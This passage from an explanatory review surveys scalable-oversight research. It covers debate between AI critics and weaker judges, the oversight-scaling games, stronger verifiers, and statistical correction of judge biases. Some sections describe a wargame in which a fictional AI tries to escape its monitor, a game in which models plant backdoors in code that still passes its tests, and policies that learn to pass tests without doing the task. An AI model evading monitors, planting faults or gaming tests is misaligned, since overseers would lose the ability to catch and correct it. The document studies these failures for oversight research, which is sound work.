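
1. A model called the proposer answers the question.
2. A critic reads the answer and decides whether it agrees.
3. Both argue for their positions over two rounds. They write at the same time, so neither sees the other's statement until the next round.
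4. The judge reads the question, the answer and the arguments, then accepts or rejects the answer.

The critic can agree with the proposer, so it doesn't have to invent objections to correct answers. In each test, one model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. The tests compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

The table shows the gain in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer scores poorly on this measure.

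| Proposer and critic (solve accuracy) | Judge (solve accuracy) | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Programming | −0.2 |

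Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the false rejection rate, which makes debate especially useful for training.

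Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate works when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. In consultancy, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. Once a critic took part, that share fell to between 16% and 31%. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule or to separate the two conditions.

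Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings, so a developer could save money by asking for one critique.

These results are the most encouraging for judging a stronger policy. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the puzzles, yet a critic improved its verdicts on a model that solved 63%. However, the judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's score, so they may have added little to its verdict. Such a system depends less on the judge's competence and more on the critic's. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers, as one might expect when a model checks work from a copy of itself.

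The critics also had no incentive to mislead, though training could give them one. Elasky and colleagues tested only the verdicts, not a policy trained on them. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, an opponent that criticised each solution delayed the decline in the policy's accuracy.

### Oversight across a wider gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker model can oversee a stronger one that is trying to defeat it. They used four games:

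- In debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy.
- In the backdoor game, an auditor looks for a fault that another model has planted in a program.
- In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer.

The researchers rated models with the Elo system from chess. If one player is rated *E*₁ and the opponent *E*₂, the first player wins with probability

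1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A player 400 points behind wins one game in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots' replies, and a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers then fitted lines showing how much skill in a role rises with general ability.

In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker more than the auditor.

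Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Suppose the final model is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, but the rules give overseers a 200-point advantage. With a single step, the overseer is effectively 300 points behind and succeeds 15% of the time. With another model halfway between them, each overseer is effectively 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time. Both steps must succeed, which happens 18% of the time. With three steps, overall success falls to 16%.

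With the best number of steps for a 400-point gap, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the wargame. All four were lower for stronger systems. These estimates are extrapolated from simple games, and a model that pretends to escape in a game might behave differently if it could really escape. Still, the estimates suggest that the kind of task matters as much as the size of the gap.

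### Judges who already expect the answer to be right

The arguments may explain less of the high figure for debate than they appear to. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the debates used questions of fixed difficulty. More capable judges may have done better because they already knew more of the answers. If so, the result reflects the judge's competence, which debate is supposed to make less important.

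Recchia and colleagues' main objection concerns what judges believe before they hear any argument. Someone who evaluates a powerful model usually knows that it tends to be right, and often knows which answer it gave. The researchers tested people under these conditions in two experiments, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

In one study, 192 people questioned a chatbot that had been right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of them first read arguments that the chatbot had written for both answers. They finished with 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, but the preregistered test showed no significant benefit. Neither group beat the chatbot's own accuracy of 75%. The two-sided arguments seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

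In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, almost the same as GPT-4's own 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the later part of the study, which offered $15 per correct answer. Participants seem to have taken evidence for any of GPT-4's claims as evidence for its conclusion.

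Another ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but a group of ten is too small to show that people judge better without the model's answer.

This objection is weaker against Elasky and colleagues' debates, where the judge also saw the answer first and the critic counteracted the judge's tendency to accept it. But those judges were models, and the critic could find faults that the judges could check. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested lines of research were likely to help a non-expert. When a policy outperforms its judge, the judge is usually justified in expecting it to be right, which makes the policy's errors harder to catch.

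### A stronger checker

Replacing the judge with a stronger one is simpler than helping it. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared a stronger checker with a model checking its own work. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters attempted each mathematics problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a checker compared one solution for each distinct answer, without knowing how many attempts had reached it. The checker could then keep the majority answer or overrule it.

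The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right. The checker followed a structured form that required it to quote the facts each solution relied on, except in the last column, where it reasoned freely.

| Problems | Majority vote | Model checks itself | Stronger checker | Stronger checker, reasoning freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 88.5 | 85.1 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
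| MATH-500 (competition level) | 56.4 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 66.0 |
| JEEBench (university entrance) | 24.0 | 21.8 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

With the same solutions and instructions, checking by the stronger gpt-oss-120b raised accuracy, while self-checking lowered it. In one problem, a customer paid $4 for each lawn-mowing after the first four. When checking, the model quoted this condition correctly but still approved a solution that charged for every mowing.

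A checker should overrule a majority vote only if its approval is stronger evidence than the vote. On the school problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78% of the time, and an answer with one vote 10% of the time. These are odds of about 3.5 to 1 and 0.11 to 1, so the majority answer starts with odds 32 times as good. To justify choosing the other answer, the checker's approval must be more than 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. This ratio, the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate, was 1.6 for self-checking and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b on these problems. Self-checking was therefore informative enough to break a tie but not to overrule a majority.

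The study can't show that greater ability made the difference, because the checker also came from another model family and had different training. The checker had also helped select half of the problems by solving them correctly. On the other half, it still raised accuracy on all three sets. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well the checker would answer those problems itself. If it did better alone, there would be little reason to choose among the small models' answers.

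This remedy can't be used for a policy that is better than every possible checker. But a checker can have an advantage without being better at solving the tasks. Elasky and colleagues' stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and gave correct verdicts on 76% to 91% of the answers they checked. Their critics had to improve on a weaker judge, while Agrawal and colleagues' self-checkers had to improve on a vote that already combined four attempts. Testing only the disputed point, as MirageCheck does, can also help without a stronger model, but it rejects more right answers.

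### Proof checkers and unit tests

Some programs can check work without the ability to produce it. A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

A proof checker's verdict covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what someone meant to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The correct formal statement is that for every number *n* there is a prime greater than *n*. If someone types "greater than 1" by mistake, the number 2 is enough to prove the statement, and the checker will accept the proof. Someone who understands the subject still has to check the statement. The checker also doesn't assess whether the theorem matters or whether a reader could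 learn anything from the proof.

Unit tests leave more unchecked, because they cover only some inputs. In Engels and colleagues' backdoor game, a planted fault counted only if the program still passed its original tests and failed on another input the attacker had chosen. More capable models succeeded more often, but their successful faults were no harder for an auditor to notice. Tests can also fail to match the task's instructions. Elasky and colleagues found such mismatches in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after debates had exposed some of them.

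Checks such as formal proof verification and program tests still work when the policy outperforms any human or AI judge. The validity of a formal proof, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a more capable policy may also be better at finding programs that pass the tests without doing the intended task, and training rewards it for finding them.

### Correcting verdicts with known error rates

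Statistical correction leaves the judge as it is and adjusts the total. If researchers know the judge's true and false acceptance rates, they can work backwards from the share of answers it accepts:

share right = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones, and 75% of a policy's answers. The policy's estimated accuracy is (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 70%.

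The formula divides by the judge's discrimination, so small errors in the measured acceptance rates matter more for weak judges. If the false acceptance rate of the judge above were really 42%, the policy's accuracy would be 69%, close to the estimate. Suppose a weaker judge accepts 70% of right answers, 60% of wrong ones, and 67% of the policy's answers. The formula again gives 70%, but if this judge's false acceptance rate were really 62%, the policy's accuracy would be 62.5%.

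Researchers usually estimate the two rates from a small set of expert labels, which makes such errors likely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the rates and the policy's failure rate together, and restricts the judge's rates to a plausible range calculated from the expert labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all the answers alike. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating separate rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. This grouping can capture some competence effects, but only if the judge's confidence is lower on questions it can't answer correctly.

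The correction can fail when the policy improves. Suppose researchers found that the first judge accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones from an old policy that was right 70% of the time. A new policy is right 80% of the time, but the judge accepts only 80% of its right answers because it rejects some that use unfamiliar methods. The judge still accepts 40% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 72% of the new policy's answers, which the formula corrects to 64%. This makes the new policy appear worse than the old one, and the corrected figure is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 72% was. To avoid this, researchers need fresh labels for each policy from experts who can still judge its answers.

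### Estimating and removing graders' biases

Other statistical models correct for the habits of individual graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to 15 trained people's ratings of news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in different ways. T5 had the highest average rating of the language models. When the researchers adjusted for the raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its ratings from harsh raters.

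The adjusted ranking may be fairer, but the study had no independent measure of quality to confirm this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a single model with source as a facet from these data. Comparing the sources therefore assumes that the separate results share a common scale. A rater's estimated severity also varied between sources, which a single correction per rater would miss.

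*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more flexible method for AI judges, which estimates the quality of the models under test together with the judges' biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers from the judge's own model family. Researchers can then calculate how much the judges would agree without those biases. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data. To correct for the judges' competence, the method would also need information on which questions each judge can answer.

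#### Why errors on particular questions remain

Correcting for a grader's average severity doesn't give the grader knowledge it lacks. In the invented example below, a grader marks four answers out of 10. It understands the first topic but not the second, where it gives every answer a 5.

| Answer | True mark | Grader's mark | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known topic, good answer | 8 | 7 | 8 |
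| Known topic, weak answer | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Unknown topic, good answer | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Unknown topic, weak answer | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The grader's average is 5 and the true average is 6, so the correction adds one mark to everything. This makes the marks on the known topic correct. On the unknown topic, the good answer's mark is still too low, by two marks, and the weak answer's is two marks too high instead of one. A separate correction for each topic would fix the averages, but the good and weak answers would still have equal marks because the grader gave both the same mark.

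The Rasch model that Cong and colleagues fitted to ratings of news summaries has the same limitation, because it gives each judge a single severity. Likewise, calibrating Sunkavalli's judges on human-scored essays left most of their error in place. Adding a term for each combination of grader and question would describe errors on particular questions more fully, but estimating these terms requires trusted marks for answers to each question.

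If the policy outperforms the judge because it knows more about certain topics, its best answers will fall in the bottom half of this table, and correcting for the judge's average severity can't recover the marks they deserve.
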